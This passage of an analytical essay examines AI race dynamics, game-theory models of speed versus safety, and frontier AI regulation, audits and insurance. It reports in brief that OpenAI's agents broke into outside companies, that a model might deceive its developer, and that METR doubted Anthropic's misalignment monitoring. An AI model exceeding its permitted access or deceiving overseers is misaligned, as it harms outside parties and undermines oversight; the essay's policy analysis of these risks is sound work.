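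Anthropic has more to lose than the reactor owner in the earlier example, whose company was worth $5 billion. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.7 trillion at its first closing price, so the threat of paying for a $200 billion disaster should make its directors more careful. But most of that value depends on profits that investors hope for, and it might disappear on the day of the disaster. According to Nolan, the company warns in the filing that the whole insurance industry may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and no payment could compensate anybody for the outcome Hubinger describes.

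The federal government, a very large customer, has punished Anthropic for restraint. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the military labeled the company a national security risk. A federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. According to the filing, other customers may delay purchases because of the dispute, whatever the courts decide.

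These restrictions concern how customers use AI, so they are only loosely related to preventing accidents. But the episode shows that a developer can lose government business by saying no, and that one with Anthropic's growth can absorb the loss, though a weaker company may not be able to.

### Who is watching?

The Berkeley sites had powerful overseers, such as Congress and the NRC. AI developers, as Barkett and colleagues point out, write their own safety frameworks, carry out most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. They compare this with the certification of the 737 MAX, in which Boeing employees did much of the safety work that the FAA was supposed to oversee. Expertise is also concentrated in the companies, so an outside body would struggle to check their work even if it had the authority.

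METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has looked more closely than most outsiders. On October 20, 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong goals was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do that much damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

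This is a worrying kind of safety to rely on. If METR is right, the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, and Anthropic's business depends on making them more capable. A carrier crew could cite its long record as evidence that its methods worked, but a developer's good record with last year's model is much weaker evidence that the next one will be safe.

Anthropic let METR see material that the public couldn't, and METR was free to publish harsh conclusions. That compares well with the Energy Department's recent treatment of its safety board. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is also willing to have evaluators work inside the company without waiting for its rivals to do the same, although it won't slow its development alone. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators whose access doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation, and the trouble at the Energy Department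 is a good argument for this. METR also can't make a company act on its findings, so Anthropic can agree with much of the review and still train its next model on schedule.

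## How does a race to be first change the choice between speed and safety?

A reactor owner who stops for a day to run a safety test loses a day's revenue but can sell just as much electricity the next day. In a race, a company that arrives a day late may lose the whole prize to a rival. If the race is to build AI, a system that escaped control could also hurt the company that came second as badly as the one that built it. Researchers have built simple models of how a single large prize and a shared disaster affect the choice between speed and safety.

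### An early model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Luck determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

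Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts safety slightly is slightly more likely to win. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if that team wins, because a losing team's precautions don't matter. With *n* equal teams, each wins one time in *n*, so the more teams there are, the less each gains from being careful. They all settle on a safety level of *μ/(en)* or 1, whichever is lower. Here *μ* measures how widely capability varies, and *e* measures how much a team minds a rival's success, where 1 means as much as a disaster.

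If *μ* and *e* are both 1, a race between two teams ends in disaster half the time, and a race among five does so 80 percent of the time. But if two teams each consider a rival's success half as good as their own, they take every precaution. The percentages depend on arbitrary units, so they are not forecasts. The model does show that a team can cut corners out of fear of what a rival would do with the prize, even if it isn't greedy.

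### Two firms and a prize of 100

In a hypothetical example, two firms race for a prize worth 100. A careful winner causes a disaster 5 percent of the time, and a hasty winner 15 percent. A hasty firm beats a careful one 80 percent of the time, but if both are careful or both are hasty, each has an even chance of winning. Each firm's payoff is its chance of winning safely times 100, minus the chance that either firm causes a disaster times the harm the disaster would do to the firm whose payoff is being calculated.

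If a disaster would do 100 of harm to each firm and both are careful, each wins safely 47.5 percent of the time and faces a 5 percent chance of disaster, for a payoff of 42.5. If one firm rushes while its rival is careful, the firm that rushes wins safely 68 percent of the time and faces a 13 percent chance of disaster, for a payoff of 55.

| A firm's own choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff if the harm is 100 | Payoff if the harm is 300 |
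|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 42.5 | 32.5 |
| Hasty | Careful | 55 | 29 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 27.5 | −2.5 |
| Careful | Hasty | 6 | −20 |
| Quits the race | Hasty | −15 | −45 |

With a harm of 100, each firm does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and get 27.5 each, although they would get 42.5 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm with no rival would choose care, which is worth 90 to it, over haste, which is worth 70. Adding one competitor triples the chance of disaster, from 5 to 15 percent, without changing the technology or how much anyone minds a disaster.

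With a harm of 300, a firm whose rival is careful gets 32.5 by being careful and 29 by rushing, so two careful firms now have no reason to change. But a firm that expects its rival to rush should still rush, because losing 2.5 is better than losing 20. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by cooperating but can each catch a rabbit alone. The choice depends on trust, and a firm in this example must be at least 83 percent sure that its rival will be careful before being careful is the better bet.

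Two hasty firms in the 300 case keep racing even though each expects a net loss. If one quit, the other would win and still cause a disaster 15 percent of the time, an average loss of 45 for the firm that quit. A firm that keeps racing faces the same average loss but also has a chance at the prize, so the size of the harm doesn't affect the choice between racing and quitting. Tan (2025) makes a similar argument in *The Suicide Region* about the United States and China, which are speeding up even though the standard theory of investment under uncertainty implies that they should wait.

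This trap exists only if all the competitors suffer the disaster. In the older model of *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that skips precautions moves faster but risks only its own setback. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game with similar rules to compare people with AI models. An unsafe company advances 1.5 steps a round instead of 1 and may lose everything it has earned, but its rival keeps its winnings. A firm facing only that kind of risk would never race at an expected loss, because it could avoid the risk by dropping out.

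### Dilemma or problem of trust?

Whether developers face a dilemma or a problem of trust depends mainly on how harmful a disaster would be relative to the benefit of winning. In the two-firm example, the situation changes from one to the other when the harm reaches about 256.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, analyzes a starker choice, whether to build superintelligence at all. If *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from a disaster, a side that expects its rival to hold back should also hold back once the chance of disaster exceeds *W/(W + D)*. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, so by their own estimates they may be in a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to hold back if the other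 does.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Their answers fit a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others will. But such answers are easy to give when nobody can test them. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

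*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models why firms in a race might find it hard to stop. Two firms advance a technology until they choose to stop, and each step forward may bring a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, each firm keeps going whatever the other does. When it is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. In the model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay, and suspects that the rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster strikes, which in the model is certain to happen. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race until disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms very rarely race forever.

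Better information about a rival doesn't always help firms stop early. If a firm can quickly detect that its rival has stopped, it may decide to wait for the rival to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh found that at moderate levels of trust, faster detection can eliminate the outcome where both stop early, and that still faster detection restores it.

Not every model of the race is a stag hunt. RAND, a research organization, modeled competition between countries, and its results suggest that incentives will continue to favor acceleration. Countries may well value coming first more than companies do, and they also find it harder to check on each other.

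### More firms, more money and promises

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) ask how the number of competitors and their resources affect the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Being first is worth an enormous amount, but AGI may bring what they call doom. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which makes doom less likely but delays arrival.

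Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring catastrophe. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, that a firm outside the market would also suffer from the catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

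Another result is that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it also makes doom less likely, because the firms can afford more of both speed and safety. Above the critical number of firms, it makes doom more likely. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a small market and reduce it in a crowded one. This complicates the idea that slack makes an organization safe, because a developer in a crowded race may spend its spare billions on reaching AGI first instead of on safety, as the Navy did when it used spare time at sea to practice.

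In the model, one firm may also improve matters by binding itself to a slower, safer approach, because its competitors should then slow down too. In the two-firm example, this works only when the firms would rush because they don't trust each other to be careful. If the harm is 300, a rival that sees a binding promise of care does best to be careful too, but if the harm is 100, it does best to rush, leaving the firm that made the promise with a payoff of 6.

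Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about a lab promising to slow down alone, finding that when one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan modeled three labs in the period between AI that automates AI engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At the pace best for all three together, they take 69 months, with a 4.1 percent chance.

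Gan then tried to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of the shared disaster. If labs stop competing for the prize but still ignore the danger they create for one another, over 90 percent of the gap in risk disappears. The prize accounts for less of the gap if the shared danger is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

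These numbers support insulating developers from competition less strongly than they seem to. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until they would choose to do so. The prize looks so important partly because the model was fitted to that assumed speed.

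### Is there only one prize?

Suppose the winner of the two-firm race gets 60 and the runner-up 40, provided there is no disaster. With a harm of 100, two careful firms can still expect 42.5 each, but a firm that rushes against a careful rival can now expect only 35.4. The dilemma has become a fairly mild problem of trust, because care is the better choice for a firm that is at least about 21 percent sure its rival will be careful too. Care remains the best response to a careful rival as long as the winner gets less than about 74.

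So far the AI market seems to have room for more than one winner. Anthropic, for example, kept growing quickly even when many customers preferred a rival's model. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a law review article, rejects the idea that AI is a market one company can serve more cheaply than several. Coming second even has advantages. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a first-mover advantage can cause companies to release AI too early, but also that companies may hold back to learn from a rival's experiments.

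The argument for a single prize is that if AI can do most of the work of improving AI, a small lead might grow until nobody else can catch up. Today's market shares are little evidence either way. According to an essay in Lawfare, a national security publication, even such a lead probably wouldn't settle a contest between countries, because there is "no finish line" unless the leader attacks its peaceful competitor. But what developers believe matters more here than who is right, because a company that expects the winner to take everything will race as though that were true.

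In the models, the race ends when someone wins, so a careful winner in the two-firm example ends the danger. If the race continues, a hasty runner-up can still cause a disaster the following year.

### Does safety always cost speed?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asserts that developing AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in everyday competition, where a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one.

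Some safety work also makes a product better. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when cheap, unchecked AI output floods a market, companies that can verify their results will have a lasting advantage. It adds that where regulation is light, firms can often skimp on checking and compete on speed until their reputations collapse or somebody sues.

Faster safety tests could do a lot of good even if they still caused some delay, because they would reduce the advantage of rushing. In the two-firm example with a harm of 100, rushing against a careful rival stops being worthwhile if the hasty firm's chance of winning drops from 80 percent to below about 63 percent. Faster tests would probably help less if the danger comes from speed itself. When every racing lab in Gan's model raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe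 fell only from 75 to 53.6 percent, a much smaller drop than slowing down achieved.

### Does a lead buy time?

Developers sometimes argue that a careful company should get ahead so that it can slow down near the end. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this. When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader can be as safe as its lead allows. If the leader considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, its safety level is only 0.1 when its lead is 0.1. Two evenly matched teams that know each other's capabilities are therefore in great danger. In the earlier case with *μ* and *e* at 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent.

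*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more encouraging result by letting firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and the risk depends on how far the leading firm has gone beyond it. If the danger is great enough, the leader pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower races. Seeing each other's progress helps here because the firms can respond to each other, whereas Armstrong's teams choose their safety once. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, since a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

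However, developers can't all gain time by racing for a lead, because one company's lead puts another behind. If a careful firm enters the two-firm race against a rival that is already hasty, it cuts the chance of disaster only from 15 to 13 percent, because it seldom wins. If the rival was careful while alone but starts rushing to stay ahead, the firm's entry raises the chance from 5 to 13 percent.

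### When firms disagree about the risk

The two-firm example assumes that both firms use the same estimates. Suppose the harm is 300, and one firm thinks haste causes a disaster 13 percent of the time instead of 15. It expects 35.4 from rushing against a careful rival, compared with 32.5 from being careful, so it rushes. The other firm still believes 15 percent, but if it expects its rival to rush, it has to rush too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls a version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome.

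The heads of AI companies seem to disagree by at least that much. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the risk is "not zero", and Hassabis that it is probably not negligible. People also disagree about what they stand to gain. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes the standpoint of people alive today and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. It finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, though it often recommends a brief pause near the end of development. A chief executive who thinks this way could agree with a rival about the dangers and still want to go faster.

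## Can one binding rule for all remove the cost of being careful?

Chief executives who disagree about the danger can still obey the same law. A uniform binding rule is a legal safety requirement that applies to every competitor, so that none gains by ignoring it. If every developer has to test a new model for three months before release, the wait costs them all money, but none falls behind the others.

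In the two-firm example with a harm of 100, rushing gains a firm 12.5 if its rival is careful and 21.5 if its rival rushes. If firms that rush expect to pay more than 21.5 in fines on average, each does better to be careful whatever the other does. An expected fine between 12.5 and 21.5 works only if each firm trusts the other to be careful. If inspectors catch only half of the firms that rush, the fine itself has to exceed 43, which is more than a careful firm expects to earn.

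If the fine is high enough, neither firm has to pay it, and both are 15 better off than without the law. Companies can therefore have a selfish reason to want regulation. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, in whose model more competitors make the race riskier, says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may support industry-wide rules because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety".

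Paul Schulman and Emery Roe, who studied the control room of California's grid, make a similar argument about dangerous industries in general. According to Hoyle (2018), in *ORCHSE Book Review*, they observe that effective regulators raise standards across a whole sector, which helps to stop rivals from undercutting safety to gain an advantage. For this to work, the rule needs:

1. a standard that an inspector can measure;
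2. inspectors with enough skill and access to find violations;
3. penalties that cost more than cheating gains, after allowing for the chance of getting away with it;
4. reach over every serious rival, including newcomers and foreign companies.

### One greasing schedule for every airline

Airline regulation comes fairly close to meeting all four conditions. After the Alaska Airlines crash in 2000, the FAA ordered every US airline with that type of jet to grease the tail mechanism at least every 650 flight hours, about four times as often as Alaska had. Before the order, an airline that greased more often than its rivals paid for extra work that passengers couldn't see. Afterward, all of them had to pay for it and could still compete on fares. An inspector can check the interval in a maintenance log, and the FAA can ground an aircraft that misses it, which costs the airline far more than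 greasing it on time.

Common rules also cover aircraft design, pilots' training and working hours, and each airline's maintenance program. Foreign airlines can't avoid these rules entirely, because the FAA checks whether other governments supervise their airlines properly. If a government doesn't, its airlines can't add flights to the United States. Under this system, US airlines have competed on price since 1978 while fatal accidents have become very rare.

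Airlines also learn from one another's mistakes. NASA runs a reporting system for the FAA that receives more than 50,000 anonymous reports of near misses each year, according to Hoyle. NASA can't fine anybody, so pilots have less to fear from reporting. Christopher Hart, a former head of the NTSB, credits the system with significant improvements in safety.

The greasing order is less encouraging in one respect, because the FAA had accepted the longer intervals and issued the order only after 88 people had died. Many other aviation rules were also written after accidents. An industry can write its rules this way only if it can survive the accidents from which it learns what to require.

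### Boeing's race with Airbus

In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. The next year American Airlines, which had been buying only Boeing jets, prepared a large order for Airbus planes. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but designing one would have taken too long, so it put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The engines were larger and sat farther forward, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's command, and it let the software act on a reading from a single sensor.

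Boeing and Airbus both had to get their aircraft certified under broadly similar rules, but Boeing could save time and money through an exception. A manufacturer that modifies an old design doesn't have to meet every new requirement, and pilots who already fly the old version need less training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the new 737 MAX required simulator training. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to treat the MCAS software as a minor change, and persuaded the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

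The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. About 45 people in an FAA office oversaw a Boeing unit of roughly 1,500. Important FAA officials didn't know that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development.

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA estimated afterward that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed another 157 people, and regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. The US grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing around $20 billion. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA.

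These losses were much larger than anything Boeing could have saved by avoiding simulator training, so the penalty for carelessness wasn't too small. Like Millstone's managers in the 1990s, Boeing's managers evidently didn't expect to pay it. The inspection failed, and the exception for modified designs let Boeing respond to competition by getting around the common standard. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020. The MAX crashes are good evidence that a binding rule can fail when the company checks its own compliance, but airlines' overall record suggests that the system still works much better than no common rule would.

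### What AI law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a common safety standard for frontier developers. Under *Article 55*, companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, have to test them, assess and mitigate serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed.

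These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could start enforcing them a year later. According to its guidance, models already on the market before then have until August 2027, so the oldest products get the most time. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research or development before selling them. Article 55 covers risks that arise during development, but a powerful model that a company never sells and uses only to build better AI may fall outside the law.

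The European Commission's *Article 101* lets it fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, 3 percent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. But if obeying a rule caused a delay that lowered Anthropic's value of roughly $1.7 trillion by just 1 percent, shareholders would lose $17 billion, over eight times the fine. The Commission's power to take a model off the European market is a much stronger threat, though the Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to begin with technical discussions.

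The threat's credibility depends partly on having enough inspectors. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. The FAA office that missed the problems with the 737 MAX was slightly larger and oversaw only one manufacturer. The think tank Pour Demain has called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Still, the AI Office soon used its powers, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

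California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), lets developers choose their own level of safety. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must address catastrophic risks, which the act defines as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a developer that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the money. Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

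A law that holds companies to their own promises can even put a careful company at a disadvantage. Suppose one developer promises to halt training when a test gives an alarming result, and its rival promises only to hold a meeting. If both get that result and keep training, only the first has broken the law, so companies have a reason to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act began with a firmer standard. The version the legislature passed in 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The state then replaced it with a version much like California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for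 a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Enforcement begins in January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Developers can still weaken a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Under these terms, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause training.

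| Law | What it requires | Maximum penalty | Who is outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Reducing serious risks, but to no fixed level | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market | Models not offered in the EU, and research models before sale |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure, and following one's own framework | $1 million per violation | Models trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer; developers with revenue up to $500 million escape most duties |
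| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Disclosure, and following one's own framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in California, plus government bodies |
| Federal law | No binding safety rule for frontier models | None | Every developer |

Neither state has much like aviation's near-miss reporting. A California State Assembly analysis lists the changes that weakened SB 53, including one that limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but an incident usually qualifies only if somebody has died or been injured. The main exception is when a model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into at least two outside companies in July 2026, but the break-ins probably did too little damage to be reportable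 unless that exception applied. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, though it was working on one.

### Washington and the states

The federal government has so far done more to oppose state rules than to replace them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In the order, he objected to 50 discordant state regimes. A single national rule would make it easier to hold every American developer to the same standard, but an order that blocks state rules without creating a national one leaves them without a common standard.

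Members of Congress have proposed ways to fill the gap. A draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither seems to have become law by early December.

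The power to block a release would provide the large penalty needed, because a developer can't treat a ban as a business expense. A duty of care would work more slowly, because it requires a company to take reasonable precautions, and courts usually decide what was reasonable after somebody gets hurt. If every developer takes the same shortcut, each can argue that its behavior was normal, but courts don't have to accept this. In 1932 a US appeals court blamed a tugboat company for not giving its crews working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, even though most of its competitors didn't supply radios either.

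### Who checks the company's work?

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that large AI companies will need a plan for reducing risks and an independent audit every year. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that the law passed with broad support.

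Massachusetts may go further. Its Senate voted in July 2026 to make the largest developers hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risks every four months. The audits in Illinois mainly check whether a company is following its own safety policy, according to CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a short Chinese news summary. The evaluators in Massachusetts would judge whether the model itself is dangerous, and the company would have to publish the results. But the state couldn't use the findings to stop development, and fines would reach only $3 million. The bill passed by the state's House has no AI provisions. Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026) reports that the two chambers were still negotiating as of December 6, with a deadline of January 5.

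An audit is useful only if the auditor can see enough. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and who makes safety decisions. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading developers soon be audited at the second level, and say the top two aren't yet feasible.

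They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models. This is a good argument for the shorter interval in Massachusetts. They would add automatic monitoring and a new review after a major release or accident, so that nobody relies on a yearly report about a model that has since changed.

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one, so auditors competing for the work have a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem, and Congress created a board to inspect auditors after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, along with rules against shopping for favorable auditors and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies.

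### Could an insurer do the inspecting?

Insurance is another way to pay for inspection. If the law required every developer to insure against catastrophes, insurers would have their own money at risk and a reason to check how careful their customers were. But insurance also creates moral hazard, where a company takes less care because someone else will pay for its accidents. Trout argues that insurance makes an industry safer only when the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this loss of care. Insurers can encourage care by charging careless customers more, monitoring them, leaving them to pay part of any loss, or refusing to cover them.

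Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and a careless one has a 1 in 200 chance. Full coverage would cost the careful developer $50 million a year on average and the careless one $250 million, so carelessness would add $200 million a year to a developer's costs even if no accident occurred. If the insurer can't tell the developers apart and charges both $150 million, neither would pay less by being careful. And if the law requires only $100 million of coverage, the difference in price falls to $0.4 million a year, too little for a frontier developer to notice.

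Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate that covers catastrophic risks at a few major developers, rather than a broad one that covers many smaller risks thinly. A specialized insurer should have a monopoly, because competing insurers sometimes charge too little for a risk to win customers. Ideally, it would be a mutual, which its customers own. They would pay for one another's accidents, so they'd have good reason to want strict inspections. The law should stop a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it wholly owns, because it would then be insuring itself.

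Trout works for an AI insurance company, so the large role the proposal gives insurers isn't surprising. The obvious weakness is that nobody has the accident records needed to tell whether a developer's risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 200. Trout responds with examples of how insurers have priced nuclear accidents, terrorism and pandemics, which also have few precedents. But even if the insurer gets the price right, a premium of $200 million a year is small compared with the value of winning an AI race. The insurer's power to refuse coverage probably matters more, since a developer that needs insurance to operate would have to stop without it. The insurer would then be acting as a licensing agency, and it could do nothing about a disaster too large for anybody to pay for.

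### When companies lobby against the rules they want

AI companies that support common rules have not always supported particular bills. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who criticizes the industry, wrote of a "long history of tech companies messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, according to Axios. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

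OpenAI's position is at least partly consistent, since a company can reasonably want one national rule in place of several different ones. It said that frequent reviews under a Massachusetts proposal would delay the release of models that help defend against cyberattacks, and preferred that states follow Illinois and require one audit a year. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes the Massachusetts proposal as the strictest state-level AI safeguards in the country. In September, OpenAI also endorsed a federal measure that would require independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

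But the Massachusetts rule would also cover OpenAI's largest American rivals, so OpenAI can't say that it alone would lose time. It objects to the burden of the rule itself, even when its competitors bear the same burden. Google also opposed the proposal, while Anthropic supported it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Supporting a specific bill that might pass is better evidence of sincerity than calling for regulation in general. Anthropic may also expect strict audits to help it because it sells itself as the careful company, but a rule can benefit both the public and its supporters.

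The state laws became weaker before they took effect. California cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and an earlier version of its bill would have required audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee. Lobbying probably contributed, although New York's later changes also brought its law into line with California's. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said many in Washington were "captive to special interests", as Dougherty reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). A politician signing a law that Congress hasn't matched has a motive to say this, but the cuts in both states give the complaint some support.

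### Small companies and full checklists

Rules can also protect big companies from small ones. If an audit costs $5 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.01 percent of its revenue, while a startup with $50 million pays 10 percent. California and New York address this by exempting developers with revenue up to $500 million from most of the duties. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing could train a very powerful model and escape most of the law. A threshold based on computing power or test results would match the danger better.

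If rules do keep out some newcomers, this may have some benefit for safety, since a race with fewer firms is less dangerous in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. But customers might pay higher prices, and a regulator that depends on three companies for its information may find it hard to stand up to them.

Box-ticking is a more serious danger because it uses up money and attention and can make everyone feel safer than they are. Schulman and Roe suggest that regulators regularly ask whether their inspections improve safety or mostly produce minimum compliance. They also worry about measures that only look backward and about hostile relations that make safety management rigid. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own tests instead of confirming the ones a company picked. That should make the tests harder to game, but it makes a common rule less uniform, and so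 less fair, since two auditors might treat the same model differently.

### What should the rule say?

An airline inspector can measure the wear on a nut and look up how much is too much, but nobody can yet measure the chance that an AI model will escape its developer's control, or look up what chance is too high. Even with unusual access to Anthropic's evidence, METR couldn't rule out that Anthropic's models were pursuing the wrong goals. If a legislature wrote today's tests into law, they might be useless within a year.

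But a rule can remove some of the competitive disadvantage of being careful without setting an acceptable level of risk. It could require every developer to give outside evaluators 60 days with a new model before releasing it. An inspector can count the days, so no developer would have to worry that a rival was skipping them. To slow the race, the rule would also have to limit how developers used the model internally during those 60 days. Otherwise they could use it to build the next one.

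The law could also make developers prove that a model is safe enough, much as Britain required nuclear companies to show they could stay safe before making large organizational changes. A developer that wanted to proceed would then have to develop the missing methods for proving safety. The weak point is that the regulator has to recognize a bad argument, and most people who could are employed by the developers. Paying inspectors more would help, and it would cost very little compared with what the companies are spending.

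### Rivals in other countries

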